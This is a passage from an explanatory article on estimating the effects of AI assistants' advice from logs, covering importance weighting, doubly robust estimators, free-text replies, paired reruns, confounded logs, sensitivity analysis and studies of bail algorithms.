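Like weighting, the formula came from survey statistics, where Cassel, Särndal and Wretman proposed it in 1976. Dudík and colleagues applied it to evaluating decision rules and tested it on nine classification datasets whose right answers they knew. On a set of 20,000 images of printed letters, the typical error was 0.213 for the model alone, 0.049 for weighting and 0.030 for the doubly robust estimate. On three other datasets, weighting and the doubly robust estimate had practically equal errors. In a separate test, which estimated average visits to an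 internet portal, the doubly robust estimate's error was on average 13.6% lower than that of weighting.

These tests used exact propensities, so they show how much a rough model can reduce noise but not how well the method works when the propensities are inaccurate. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008) warns that estimates of causal effects can be very sensitive to modelling assumptions because so much of the data is missing.

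### How uncertain the estimate is

The usual 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For "always say see a doctor", the standard error is about 3.9 points with ordinary weights, 3.0 with self-normalised weights and 2.9 with the doubly robust estimate, even if the model is ten points off. The interval is therefore about 58% to 74% with ordinary weights and about 60% to 72% with the doubly robust estimate. Better formulas can't narrow the interval much further, because they all use data from the same 120 mild users.

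Comparisons between similar rules can be much more precise than estimates of either rule alone. The newer model's estimated booking rate is 48.6%, with a standard error of about 1.7 points. That is 0.6 points lower than the old model's rate, and the difference has a standard error of only 0.6 points. Most users would hear the same advice from both models, so chance differences in how they respond largely cancel. We still can't tell from the log whether the newer model would lose six bookings or none.

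The usual interval can be badly wrong when the important records are very rare. Suppose the assistant told one in 1,000 mild users to see a doctor. A log with 600 mild users would contain no such record more than half the time. The analyst would then estimate a booking rate of about 36%, with an interval from roughly 32% to 40%, when the true rate is 66%. The interval is narrow because the records that would have widened it are missing. Checking the weights would reveal the problem, since they would average about 0.4 instead of 1.

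Kuzborskij and colleagues derived a lower limit for the self-normalised estimate that holds with a stated probability at any sample size. In the test with 10,000 records, this limit was below the true value in all 100 repetitions, but by a wide margin. A method that is guaranteed only for very large samples gave a limit much closer to the true value, but at strict confidence levels that limit was above the true value more often than it should have been.

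Caution helps when a company uses a log to choose between rules, because the rule with the highest estimate may be the one whose few heavily weighted records turned out well. Kuzborskij and colleagues used each method to choose among three rules on eight real datasets. When they chose the rule with the highest lower limit, the average score was 0.90 or 0.91 on every dataset. When they chose the rule with the highest doubly robust estimate, the average ranged from 0.21 to 0.91. One of the three candidates was always an ideal rule, which makes the task easier than a real choice between several mediocre ones.

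Testing more rules also raises the chance that a bad one looks good, though the margin of error needed to account for this grows slowly with the number of rules. Agarwal and colleagues mention a calculation in which the data for 21 ordinary A/B tests is enough to evaluate a billion rules. This applies only if the logging rule gave every relevant piece of advice often enough.

### Advice that the logging rule never gave

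Suppose the assistant had never told a mild user to see a doctor. Weighting then estimates that 36% of users would book under "always say see a doctor", because only severe users contribute. If the analyst instead estimates the share who wouldn't book, weighting gives 4%, which implies that 96% would. The estimates differ because the mild users, who make up 60% of the total, count as zero in both.

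*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) points out that this error is bias, not noise, so clipping can't fix it. If outcomes are penalties, zero is the best possible score, so a rule that gives a lot of untried advice can look excellent. The paper compares three ways to deal with the problem.

The company can ban advice that isn't in the log, which is safe but rules out any improvement that depends on such advice. It can fill the gap with a model's predictions, but then its estimate for those users is only as accurate as the model. Or it can consider only rules that rarely give untried advice. If a new rule would send 5% of mild users to a doctor, the untried advice would reach 3% of all users and could make the estimated booking rate at most three points too low. Sachdeva and colleagues found this last approach particularly effective.

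An analyst who doesn't want to rely on a model can report a range. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) estimates the part of the answer that the log supports and puts limits on the rest. With no further assumptions, the booking rate in the example is between 36% and 96%. The range narrows under monotonicity, the assumption that "see a doctor" never puts anyone off booking. At least the 20% of mild users who book after "wait" would then also book after "see a doctor", which raises the lower limit to 48%.

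Khan and colleagues mainly assume instead that similar users respond similarly. Suppose the log has a severity score from 0 to 10, and the assistant never told anyone below 4 to see a doctor. At a score of 4, 70% of users who got this advice booked an appointment. If that rate changes by at most five percentage points for each step in severity, between 60% and 80% of users at a score of 2 would book after getting the advice. The analyst can't confirm the five-point limit from the log, so they should try several limits and report how the range changes.

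Collecting new data would be better. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) proposes experimenting only with the advice the log lacks and using the log for everything else. For a health assistant, this is reasonable only if the missing advice is safe to try. Telling a few users with mild symptoms to see a doctor is probably safe, but telling people with severe symptoms to wait may not be.

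Other logs might also fill the gap. In *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2025) combine records from similar settings, such as several hospitals, and use a model to adjust for the differences. They tested this method on data from a video app, divided into ten artificial settings. With only one record per option in the setting of interest, the method's mean squared error was about a seventh of that of the best existing method. But each user responded to a given video the same way in every setting, although the settings differed in their users and in which videos the logging rule favoured. Patients at two real hospitals might respond differently to the same advice, which would make combining their records riskier.

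These methods all treat advice as a choice from a short list. With free text, almost every reply is new, so overlap is usually missing. Systems that learn as they run cause a related problem by giving unpromising advice less and less often. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) adapts weighting to these shrinking propensities.

### A health coach with seven users

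Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, applied these methods to an AI advisor. Seven students discussed data from their phones and wearable devices with a coach built on a language model. Over 23 sessions, they rated 280 of its replies from one to five stars. For each reply, the coach could search the web, run code, send an email or use no tool, and it could answer briefly or in detail. Ozolcer and Bae estimated how four rules for making these choices would have performed.

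| Rule | Objective score | User rating (standardised) | Weighted total (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use a tool | 0.328 | −0.623 | 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) |
| Always use a tool | 0.229 | −0.654 | 0.304 (0.001 to 0.524) |
| Use simple triggers | 0.309 | −0.625 | 0.006 (−0.111 to 0.174) |
| Triggers adjusted for health literacy | 0.253 | −0.656 | 0.113 (−0.016 to 0.284) |

Always using a tool has the best total, but its interval overlaps with those of all the other rules, which are the useful comparison. Its interval just excludes zero, which doesn't show that the rule is better than anything, because zero has no special meaning on this scale. The interval also doesn't account for picking the best of four rules.

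The ranking depends on how the researchers combined the scores. Always using a tool ranks last on the objective score and slightly below never using one on user ratings. It ranks first only on the total, which gives extra weight to tool results for users with high health literacy. A tool that works scores +1, one that fails scores −1, and using none scores 0. Since the tools worked more than 80% of the time, the average use scored about 0.6, whether or not the user needed it.

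Another weakness is that the coach didn't log the propensities, so Ozolcer and Bae estimated them from the conversations. Their estimates for the choice of tool were off by about 16 percentage points on average. If the estimate is 0.2 and the truth is 0.36, a reply that should have a weight of 2.8 gets 5. They capped weights at 50 and report that at most 0.29% reached the cap, but a reply with a weight of 40, below the cap, would still count as much as 40 replies with a weight of 1. The effective sample size would have been more informative.

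The 280 replies also provide less information than 280 independent observations would, because they came from only seven people. The researchers calculated the intervals by resampling whole sessions, which is better than treating each reply as independent but doesn't account for several sessions coming from the same person. If people differ in how they respond to tools, which is one of the study's main claims, the intervals are probably too narrow.

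That claim is very weakly supported. Ozolcer and Bae divided the seven users into four groups by health literacy and confidence in their own abilities, and they report that constant tool use would harm those with low literacy and high confidence. At least one of the four groups has only one member, so the estimated harm could reflect a single student's dislike of charts.

Ozolcer and Bae acknowledge that the sample is small and narrow and that the estimated propensities can bias the results. Researchers can use data like these to get ideas for what to test and to show that the analysis software works, but not to justify choosing one rule over another, let alone a different rule for each kind of user. Even with correct propensities, reducing the margin of error on the best total from about 0.26 to 0.1 would take around seven times as many sessions, preferably with many more people. The coach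 could also choose at random whenever using a tool and not using one both seem reasonable, and record the probability of its choice each time.

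## Estimating effects when the advice is free text

The assistant in the earlier examples chose between two phrases, but real assistants write whole paragraphs, and two users with the same stomach pain will usually get different ones. Almost every reply in the log appears only once, so an analyst can't count how often people acted on it. The analyst can still calculate importance weights, but they are close to useless for replies of ordinary length.

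### Why the weights explode

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and draws each one at random, with probabilities that depend on the text so far. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its importance weight is a product too:

weight = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T

Here r is the new model's probability for a token divided by the old model's, and T is the number of tokens. If r is 1.05 for every token of a 200-token reply, the weight is 1.05 to the power of 200, or about 17,000. The user who got this reply then counts as about 17,000 users, even though the two models' probabilities differ by only 5% on each token.

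Because weights average 1, a reply like this has to be balanced by many replies with weights near zero. The variance of the weights grows exponentially with length, as noted in *VESPO* (2026), a paper on training language models. Suppose each r is independently either 1.1 or 0.9, with equal probability. A log of 10,000 replies with 200 tokens each then has an effective sample size of about 1,370. For replies of 1,000 tokens, the same calculation gives less than one.

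People who train a language model on text from an older version have the same problem, but their shortcuts don't help much here. One is to weight each token separately. According to *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), this corrects the choice of each token but not the preceding text, which the old model wrote. If the new model would open with a question about fever, reweighting single tokens won't add that question to the log. Another shortcut is to use the average ratio per token. If that average is 1.05, a reply of 20 tokens and one of 200 both get a weight of 1.05, although their true weights are about 2.7 and 17,000.

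*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes a compromise: multiplying the ratios only up to the token in question. This reduces the noise for early tokens. But users act after reading the whole reply, so an analyst estimating their actions has to multiply the ratios all the way to the last token.

### Conversations of several turns

Many users ask a follow-up question, which depends on the assistant's first reply. The weight of a conversation is the product of the weights of the assistant's replies. The user's messages need no weights, because she would write the same thing after the same exchange whichever model produced it. Five replies with a weight of 3 each give the conversation a weight of 243. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) warns that in long records of AI agents at work, the weights can span several orders of magnitude.

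Weighting only the assistant's final reply estimates how a new model would perform in conversations shaped by the old model's earlier replies. Suppose the old model usually starts with "wait", and worried users respond by describing their symptoms in more detail. A new model that starts with "see a doctor" would rarely get those descriptions, so the estimate would be for situations the new model would seldom create.

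Randomisation doesn't remove this difficulty if the analyst wants the effect of what happened in the conversation. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) imagine a study that randomly assigns people to a civil or an uncivil chatbot and then asks what they think of democratic institutions. A therapist who gets the uncivil chatbot calms it down, while an internet troll insults it and the exchange escalates. The analyst can still compare the two assigned groups, but can't validly compare people by how uncivil their conversations became, because their own character shaped the conversation and may also shape their views.

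### Evaluating instructions instead of replies

The simplest way out is to randomise something upstream of the text. Suppose that at the start of each conversation the assistant picks one of four standing instructions at random, such as "be brief" or "stress urgency", and logs which one it picked. The probability of a reply is then the probability of the instruction multiplied by the probability that the model writes that reply under that instruction. If the target rule uses the same model, the second factor cancels:

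[π(a|x) × p(s|x, a)] ÷ [p₀(a|x) × p(s|x, a)] = π(a|x) ÷ p₀(a|x)

Here x is the context, a is the instruction, s is the reply, π is the target rule and p₀ is the logging rule. To evaluate the rule "always stress urgency", the analyst gives a weight of 4 to the users who had that instruction and 0 to everyone else. The weight stays at 4 however long the conversation gets, and the estimate includes everything that followed from the instruction.

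This requires the model to stay the same. If the company replaces it, the old log shows only how people responded to the old model's version of urgent advice. The method also covers only the instructions that the company tried. With 1,000 candidate instructions instead of four, the weights would be around 1,000 and most of the old problems would return.

### Sharing information between similar replies

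Different instructions often lead to similar text. Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025) use this in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* to keep the weights small. They compare how often the two rules produce text similar to the logged reply, rather than how often they produce that exact reply or use the exact logged instruction.

Suppose the log contains "It would be sensible to see a doctor this week." The analyst generates 100 replies to the same user message under the old rule and 100 under the new one, then counts how many in each set are close to the logged reply. If 20 of the old rule's replies and 50 of the new rule's are close, the logged reply gets a weight of 50 ÷ 20 = 2.5. A *kernel* is a formula that converts the distance between two texts into a similarity score, so closer matches count more. Its *bandwidth* sets how far apart two texts can be and still count as similar.

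Matching replies by similarity makes overlap easier to satisfy, because the old rule only needs to have produced something similar to each reply the new rule might give. But the analyst must assume that users respond in nearly the same way to similar replies. A wider bandwidth, which gives more weight to less similar replies, makes the estimate steadier but this assumption less plausible. For example, "see a doctor this week" and "see a doctor this week only if it gets worse" share most of their words and might well score as similar on a general-purpose measure, though users could respond to them very differently.

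Kiyohara and colleagues use these weights to learn which instruction to choose for each user, not to estimate a single effect. In a simulation with 1,000 possible instructions, their method did better with 500 records than the competing methods did with 8,000. However, the simulated response changed smoothly with the text, so the simulation satisfied the method's main assumption by design.

Their other test used a real language model, which wrote film descriptions under 1,000 possible prompts. With 50,000 records, the method improved on unprompted descriptions by about five times as much as its competitors did on average. A second model, trained on film ratings, predicted how much each user would like each description, and no viewers took part. The result is encouraging for large sets of prompts, but the test did not involve high-stakes decisions such as whether to go to hospital.

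### Estimating the effect of one feature

The effect of one exact text may be less useful to know than the effect of a feature that many texts share. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a lecturer who wants a course description that attracts more students. Almost no description occurs twice, and even if she could find the single best one, she couldn't use it for every course. It would help her more to know whether formal or informal descriptions attract more students. Similarly, an overseer of a health assistant could ask how urgent wording affects what users do.

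Texts with a given feature usually differ from texts without it in other ways too, which makes the feature's effect hard to isolate. Adjusting for the full text doesn't solve this, because the full text reveals whether the feature is present, so no text without the feature can be comparable to one with it. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) shows that automatic summaries of a text can cause the same loss of overlap, and that masking the feature before summarising helps. Removing every trace of the feature would also remove information about other attributes that need adjusting for, since they are often correlated with it.

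Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, propose a different solution. They use it to estimate how a military background affected ratings in an earlier experiment, in which 1,886 Americans rated biographies of congressional candidates from 0 to 100. First, they had Llama 3, an open language model, repeat each biography word for word, and recorded 4,096 numbers from its internal state. They then trained a small neural network to condense these numbers into a summary that helps predict the ratings. Because the network isn't trained to predict military background, the summary can leave that feature out. Finally, they used the summary to estimate both the ratings and the probability of a military background (the propensity), and combined the two in a doubly robust estimate of the effect.

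| Method | Effect of military background (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Imai and Nakamura's | +4.9 | 1.9 to 8.6 |
| Older text model, outcome predictions only | −4.3 | −4.3 to −4.2 |
| Older text model, with propensities | +45.7 | 33.7 to 57.7 |

The same data produced three estimates, and no two of their intervals overlap. Nobody knows the true effect, but there is good reason to distrust the older methods here. They estimated a propensity below 1% or above 99% for all 5,291 ratings, which left practically no overlap between treated and untreated ratings.

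The new method depends on *separability*, the assumption that one could change the feature without changing the other relevant features. Imai and Nakamura tested this with simulated ratings of 4,000 biographies. When the feature was military background and the confounders were topic and sentiment, their 95% intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time. When the feature and the confounder were two overlapping topics, every method failed, including theirs.

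The experiment also assigned biographies to readers at random. But an assistant chooses its words to suit the user, so an analyst working from its log would have to adjust for both the user's situation and the rest of the text.

The effect of a feature can depend on where it appears in the text. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, reanalysed an experiment in which about 4,000 people read short arguments for American support of the Hong Kong protesters. The effect of mentioning an existing American commitment to Hong Kong varied with where the mention appeared. Likewise, a warning in the first line of a health reply may have a different effect than it would in the last line.

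All this assumes that the analyst knows which feature to study. Wibisono and Wang's method instead searches for the feature with the most influence on the outcome. They tested it on real online comments with invented outcomes that depended only on how formal the comment was. On a scale where a perfect split by formality scores 2.0, the feature the method found scored 1.4, while the best split by topic scored 0.24. This is a good result, but the case was easy because only one feature mattered. They recommend the method mainly for exploration, which seems right, and an overseer could use it to decide what to test next.

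### Using the generator's own randomness

The methods above either treat a language model's randomness as a nuisance or avoid it, as Imai and Nakamura do by requiring a model that always produces the same text from the same prompt. In *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) treat that randomness as a source of experiments. When chance decides whether an assistant's reply to a message is urgent or calm, the exchange is an experiment with one participant, the user.

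To use these experiments, the analyst needs to know what else the user could have received. The simplest way is to have the model write a second reply to the same input, which the user never sees. The analyst then keeps only the users whose two replies differ in urgency. Among them, the estimated effect is

average outcome of users who saw the urgent reply − average outcome of users who saw the calm one

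Suppose 10,000 people consult the assistant, with the same mix of symptoms and the same booking rates as in the first example. An urgent reply has the same effect as "see a doctor" did in that example, and a calm reply has the same effect as "wait". The model writes an urgent reply 20% of the time when symptoms are mild and 80% of the time when they are severe. The log doesn't record severity.

| Users | Both replies urgent | One urgent, one calm | Both replies calm |
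|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (6,000) | 240 | 1,920 | 3,840 |
| Severe (4,000) | 2,560 | 1,280 | 160 |

In the middle column, each user was equally likely to see either reply. So 960 mild and 640 severe users saw the urgent reply, and 1,056 of these 1,600 booked (66%). The calm reply also went to 960 mild and 640 severe users, and 576 of them booked (36%). The difference of 30 points is the true effect, and the analyst can calculate it without knowing anyone's symptoms. The raw comparison of all urgent with all calm replies would again give 53 points.

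This works because both replies in a pair were written for the same user, so whatever made the model more likely to write an urgent reply, recorded or not, affected both. The analyst has to leave out users with two urgent or two calm replies, since chance couldn't have changed which kind they got. Counting them as showing no effect would shrink the estimate to 9.6 points, 32% of its proper size.

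#### What the method requires

The company must save the exact input, generate the second reply with the same model version and settings, and choose at random which reply to show the user. If another program always picks the more cautious of two drafts, the other draft had no chance of being shown. If the model's randomness is switched off, the two replies will be identical, so there will be nothing to compare.

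Some systems pick two candidate replies and show one more often, say 80% of the time. The analyst then needs to weight users who saw that reply by 1/0.8 and users who saw the other by 1/0.2. If nobody logged these probabilities, Athey and colleagues suggest working them out from the model's token probabilities or by rerunning the system. For example, an analyst could rerun it until the kind of reply the user got has come up five times. If that takes 24 runs, the estimated weight is 24 ÷ 5 = 4.8. Estimates made this way are right on average.

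These weights would be wrong when the two replies are independent, as in the example. However rare urgent replies are, the urgent reply in a mixed pair was as likely to come first as the other one, so there is no imbalance to correct. Among the 1,920 mild users with mixed pairs, dividing the 480 bookings after urgent replies by the 20% probability of urgency would give 2,400 bookings, a booking rate of 125%.

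Reruns can also make ordinary weighting workable. If 20 of 100 reruns for a given message are urgent, the propensity of urgency is about 0.2, so an urgent reply gets a weight of 5. The analyst can then use the whole log, except for users whose reruns nearly all come out the same way.

Two checks can reveal problems. First, among users for whom 30% of the reruns are urgent, about 30% should have received an urgent reply. If not, the model or its settings have probably changed since the original replies. The second check is whether bookings differ according to the reply that nobody saw. In the example, users who saw a calm reply booked 36% of the time if the unseen reply was urgent and 22% if it was calm. The unseen reply can't have influenced anyone, so the gap means that the model tends to write urgently to people who are more likely to book anyway, and the raw comparison can't be trusted.

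Athey and colleagues prove their results and illustrate them with a mathematical model rather than field data. In the model, a lending website chooses pitches to suit each reader's taste for concrete detail. The more the website tailors its pitches, the more a simple regression overstates the effect of concreteness. Adjusting for readers' recorded tastes fixes this, unless the website also responds to a trait that nobody recorded. The comparison within pairs stays correct even then. Real logs will be messier, and we don't yet know how many pairs in them would differ in a feature that matters.

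The analyst can generate an alternative to any one reply in a conversation of several turns. Everything before that reply is the same for both versions, and the outcome includes whatever the user and the assistant wrote afterwards. The estimate is for making only that reply urgent, much as a micro-randomised trial measures the effect of one message. Making every reply urgent could have quite a different effect.

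### When urgent replies are also shorter and more specific

Suppose the assistant's urgent replies also tend to be shorter and to name a time, as in "Book an appointment for tomorrow morning," while the calm ones are longer and vaguer. Each user saw a randomly chosen reply, so the 30-point difference is a causal effect, but of everything that differs between the two kinds of reply.

Suppose the urgent tone adds 10 points to bookings, naming a time adds 15 and brevity adds 5. If the company instructs the model to be more urgent, and its replies also name a time and get shorter as before, the full 30 points are the right forecast for the users affected. Athey and colleagues defend their estimate on these grounds, as the effect of the feature in the form the system produces. But if a regulator bans urgent language and the replies stay short and specific, bookings will fall by only 10 points,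 a third of what an overseer would expect from the 30-point estimate.

The analyst could try to isolate the tone by keeping only pairs whose replies match in length and specificity. If 160 of the 3,200 mixed pairs match, about 80 users remain on each side, and an estimate of 10 points would have a margin of error of about 15 points. Matching also accounts only for measured features, so the urgent replies might still differ in other ways, such as being colder.

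If every urgent reply names a time, there are no matching pairs. Separability then fails in the data, and an analyst cannot isolate the effect of tone using either pairs or internal representations. Separability may also fail by definition. Nakamura and Imai point out that changing a passage's ideological orientation necessarily changes its rhetoric and content, so those changes are part of the treatment. The analyst must similarly decide whether "tomorrow morning" is part of what "urgent" means or a separate feature that accompanies it.

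The company could learn more by collecting new data than by reanalyzing old data. It could have a model rewrite calm replies to change only their tone, check the rewrites, and randomly show users one version or the other. The check matters because a rewrite may change more than the tone. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) adjust a model's internal features to vary text in a controlled way. They still find that simple comparisons are significantly biased, because the other content of the text varies along with the target feature, and they correct for this statistically.

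Even an unconfounded estimate of a feature's effect is an average over many replies and users. With pairs, it covers only the users for whom the model might have written a reply either with or without the feature. If the assistant always writes urgently about chest pain, we can't learn from its log how a calm reply would affect those patients. The average also doesn't predict how people would respond to a particular reply, since an urgent tone might help when the advice is specific and annoy people when it is vague. Combining the features that do best individually could therefore produce a bad reply.

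A company can compare two whole models without deciding which features of the advice matter. Both models draft a reply to each user, and the company sends one of the two at random and compares what the two groups of users do. This is an ordinary experiment on the advice, and it requires giving some users the new model's replies.

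## Using logs in which advice was not assigned at random

Most logs come from systems that did not assign advice at random. Users pick a model from a menu, helpline staff decide what to tell a caller, or an old program sends messages by a rule that nobody wrote down. The analyst then doesn't know the propensities and, more seriously, doesn't know whether the log includes everything that influenced which advice each person received.

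Propensities missing from a log are fairly easy to estimate. Suppose nurses instead of the assistant had advised the 1,000 users in the first example, and had told 120 of the 600 users with mild cases to see a doctor. If the nurses considered only severity, the analyst can estimate the propensity as 120 ÷ 600 = 0.2 and get the same 30-point effect. When the log records many factors, the analyst can use a statistical model instead of counting.

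Adjustment can't fully remove confounding by something missing from the log, such as how worried a caller sounded. A larger log makes the estimate more precise but no less biased. A more sophisticated model doesn't help much either, because it can use only the recorded data.

When users choose a model themselves, their reasons may not be recorded anywhere. Someone who has already decided to see a doctor might pick a "thorough" model to prepare for the visit, and the booking would then look in the log like an effect of the model.

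### Adding a small randomised sample

*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies logs in which an unrecorded trait of the user affects both which model she chooses and how she judges its output. For instance, a reader who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and then rate its summaries highly, so the model's average rating partly reflects who uses it. To correct for this, Jin and Syrgkanis combine the log with a small experiment that assigns models at random and with a *replay*, in which each model writes new replies to stored inputs.

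A replay shows what each model would have written, but not how users would have responded. The experiment fills that gap. Suppose a company randomly assigns a quick model or a thorough one to a few hundred users with the same mild symptoms. Whichever model wrote the reply, 60% of users book after an urgent reply and 30% after a calm one. In the replay, the thorough model writes urgently 70% of the time and the quick one 40%. The expected booking rates are

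thorough: 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51%

quick: 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 30% = 42%

The company could compare the two randomised groups directly, but this calculation uses each user's response in the estimates for both models. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and the replay are enough to identify the models' effects, though adding the confounded log can make the estimates more precise.

The proof assumes that a model affects users only through its text, which would be false if users saw the model's name and trusted it more as a result. It also assumes that users' unrecorded traits don't affect what the model writes. This second assumption could fail if the model uses past chats that the company didn't save. It would usually fail in longer conversations too, because what a user writes shapes the later replies.

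*Cross-Validated Causal Inference* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to use the log. In its simplest form, the method takes a weighted average of the experiment's estimate and the log's. If the experiment gives a booking rate of 45% and the log gives 60%, a weight of 0.2 on the log produces 48%. To choose the weight, the analyst splits the experiment's data into, say, five parts, combines four of them with the log using each candidate weight, and checks how well each result predicts the fifth. The analyst repeats this with each part held out in turn and keeps the weight with the smallest average error. A badly biased log makes these predictions worse, so it gets a weight near zero.

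Jin and Syrgkanis tested this method and five others on 20 models' summaries of 48 news articles. Each method recommended a model for each article. A method's *regret* was how far its recommendations fell below the best available score on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Regret (lower is better) | 2,000 logged, 20 randomised | 2,000 logged, 200 randomised | 20,000 logged, 20 randomised | 20,000 logged, 200 randomised |
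|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0123 | 0.0123 |
| Experiment only | 0.0170 | 0.0121 | 0.0140 | 0.0118 |
| Weighted combination | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0120 | 0.0120 |

The log helped when there were only 20 randomised outcomes, but with 200 the experiment alone did slightly better than the combination of the two. These differences are small. The experiment-only method doesn't use the log, so the gap between 0.0170 and 0.0140 gives some idea of how noisy the figures are. The log alone did about as well as the combination. Apparently the confounding in this test did little harm to the choice of model, so the test is weak evidence of how well the method works on a badly confounded log.

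The best method also depended on the question. One method, which used the log only to learn a compressed description of each text, was the worst at choosing a model for each article but the most accurate at estimating the models' average scores. Its typical error in estimating those averages was 0.020, compared with 0.048 for the log alone and 0.084 for the experiment alone.

All the users were simulated. A language model scored the summaries, and the researchers weighted its scores to represent four invented types of user. They drew both the "log" and the "experiment" from the same stored outputs. They recommend confirming any real decision with a live randomised trial.

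### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

A company that can't run even a small experiment can still use *sensitivity analysis* to check how much a hidden factor could change its estimate.

Suppose a log contains 1,000 users with the same recorded symptoms. Staff told 500 of them to see a doctor, and 60% of those booked an appointment, compared with 40% of the other 500. The apparent effect is 20 percentage points, and the log contains nothing else to adjust for.

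Judging by the log, every user had even odds of getting the advice. Tan's 2006 *marginal sensitivity model* lets hidden factors multiply or divide those odds by up to a chosen number. If that number is 2, a user's odds can be anywhere from 1:2 to 2:1, so her chance is between 1/3 and 2/3. Her importance weight, 1 divided by that chance, is then between 1.5 and 3 instead of exactly 2.

The advised booking rate is highest if the 300 advised users who booked all have a weight of 3 and the 200 who didn't all have a weight of 1.5:

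(300 × 3) ÷ (300 × 3 + 200 × 1.5) = 900 ÷ 1,200 = 75%

Swapping the weights gives the lowest rate, 450 ÷ 1,050 = 43%. The same calculation for the other 500 users gives a range from 25% to 57%.

| | In the log | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking rate if advised | 60% | 43% | 75% |
| Booking rate if not advised | 40% | 25% | 57% |
| Effect (points) | +20 | −14 | +50 |

According to *A Risk-Ratio-Based Marginal Sensitivity Model for Causal Effects in Observational Studies* (2023), Zhao and colleagues developed this approach for weighted estimates in 2019. The simple ranges are somewhat too wide. The 500 advised users represent all 1,000, so their weights should sum to 1,000, but the weights that give 75% sum to 1,200. Requiring the correct total narrows the ranges to 45–70% and 30–55%, and the effect to between −10 and +40 points. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity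 Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (2021) develops tighter bounds of this kind. Neither set of ranges accounts for chance, which would widen them.

Finding the smallest hidden shift that could explain the whole effect is often more useful. Here that shift is 1.5. For example, half the users might book whatever they heard, and the other half might never book. If staff advised 60% of the first half and 40% of the second, the log would show booking rates of exactly 60% among advised users and 40% among the rest, even though the advice did nothing.

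Whether a shift of 1.5 is plausible depends on how the staff made their choices. An analyst can judge this by comparing it with the shift a recorded factor would cause if it were left out. In the first example, severity would then be a hidden factor, shifting the odds of hearing "see a doctor" by about 3 for mild users and 5 for severe ones. A shift of 1.5 is small by comparison, so the 20-point effect looks fragile.

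However, the calculation is pessimistic because it assumes the hidden factor perfectly predicts who will book. A worried tone of voice predicts booking only loosely, so it would distort the estimate less at the same odds. *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (2022) offers another alternative to the worst case by limiting the average size of the hidden shift instead of its maximum.

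### Thresholds and launch dates

Advice sometimes depends on something close to chance, even though nobody planned an experiment. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes such a case in Kentucky, where bail judges already had access to a computer-generated risk level (low, moderate or high) for each defendant. In June 2011 the state began recommending that judges not demand money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk, meaning those who scored below 14. A defendant who scores 13 is much like one who scores 14, so a jump in the judges' decisions between the two scores may be due to the recommendation.

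Albright's data cover about 131,000 cases. After the change in June 2011, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to spare defendants money bail just below the threshold than just above it. Besides the recommendation, the risk level also changed at the threshold, from moderate to high, and defendants above it were more likely to have a previous felony conviction. Both of these differences existed before the change, when the gap was already 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points as the estimated effect of the recommendation.

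Even this estimate may be slightly too high, because some judges may have ignored the risk levels until the new law required them to look. Albright estimates that judges had used the levels in about 80% of cases before then, which puts the recommendation's effect between 4.6 and 6.2 points. That is a large effect, given that only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 avoided money bail.

A second comparison, known as *difference-in-differences*, uses the launch date. After the launch, defendants at low or moderate risk became about 15 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, relative to high-risk defendants, who got no new recommendation. This estimate assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and only a few months of earlier data were available to check that. For defendants with a score of 13, this method gives an effect of 10 percentage points,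 well above the 6 estimated at the threshold. The recommendation clearly influenced judges, but the size of its effect is less certain.

A company that launches a new model in one region before another can estimate the model's effect by comparing the changes in the two regions. If the booking rate rises from 40% to 46% in the first region and from 42% to 44% in the second, the estimated effect is 4 percentage points. The estimate would be wrong if the company had picked the first region because demand was already growing there.

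Analysts can also use old experiments. Athey and colleagues note that a company might have tested a system prompt (the model's standing instructions) that made its chatbot friendlier. An analyst could use that test to estimate the effect of friendliness, but only if the prompt affected users in no other way, which is a hard condition to meet.

### Cases assigned by chance to decision-makers

Many courts assign cases by rota, so which judge decides a case is partly a matter of luck. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses this to test whether bail judges improve on an algorithm's advice when they override it. It covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges worked rotating shifts, so people arrested at the same time and place might come before a strict judge or a lenient one. The judges saw the algorithm's risk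 scores and its recommendation for each case. They overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been arrested again if she had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The records don't show this directly because judges had detained some of those low-scoring people, which is the selective labels problem again.

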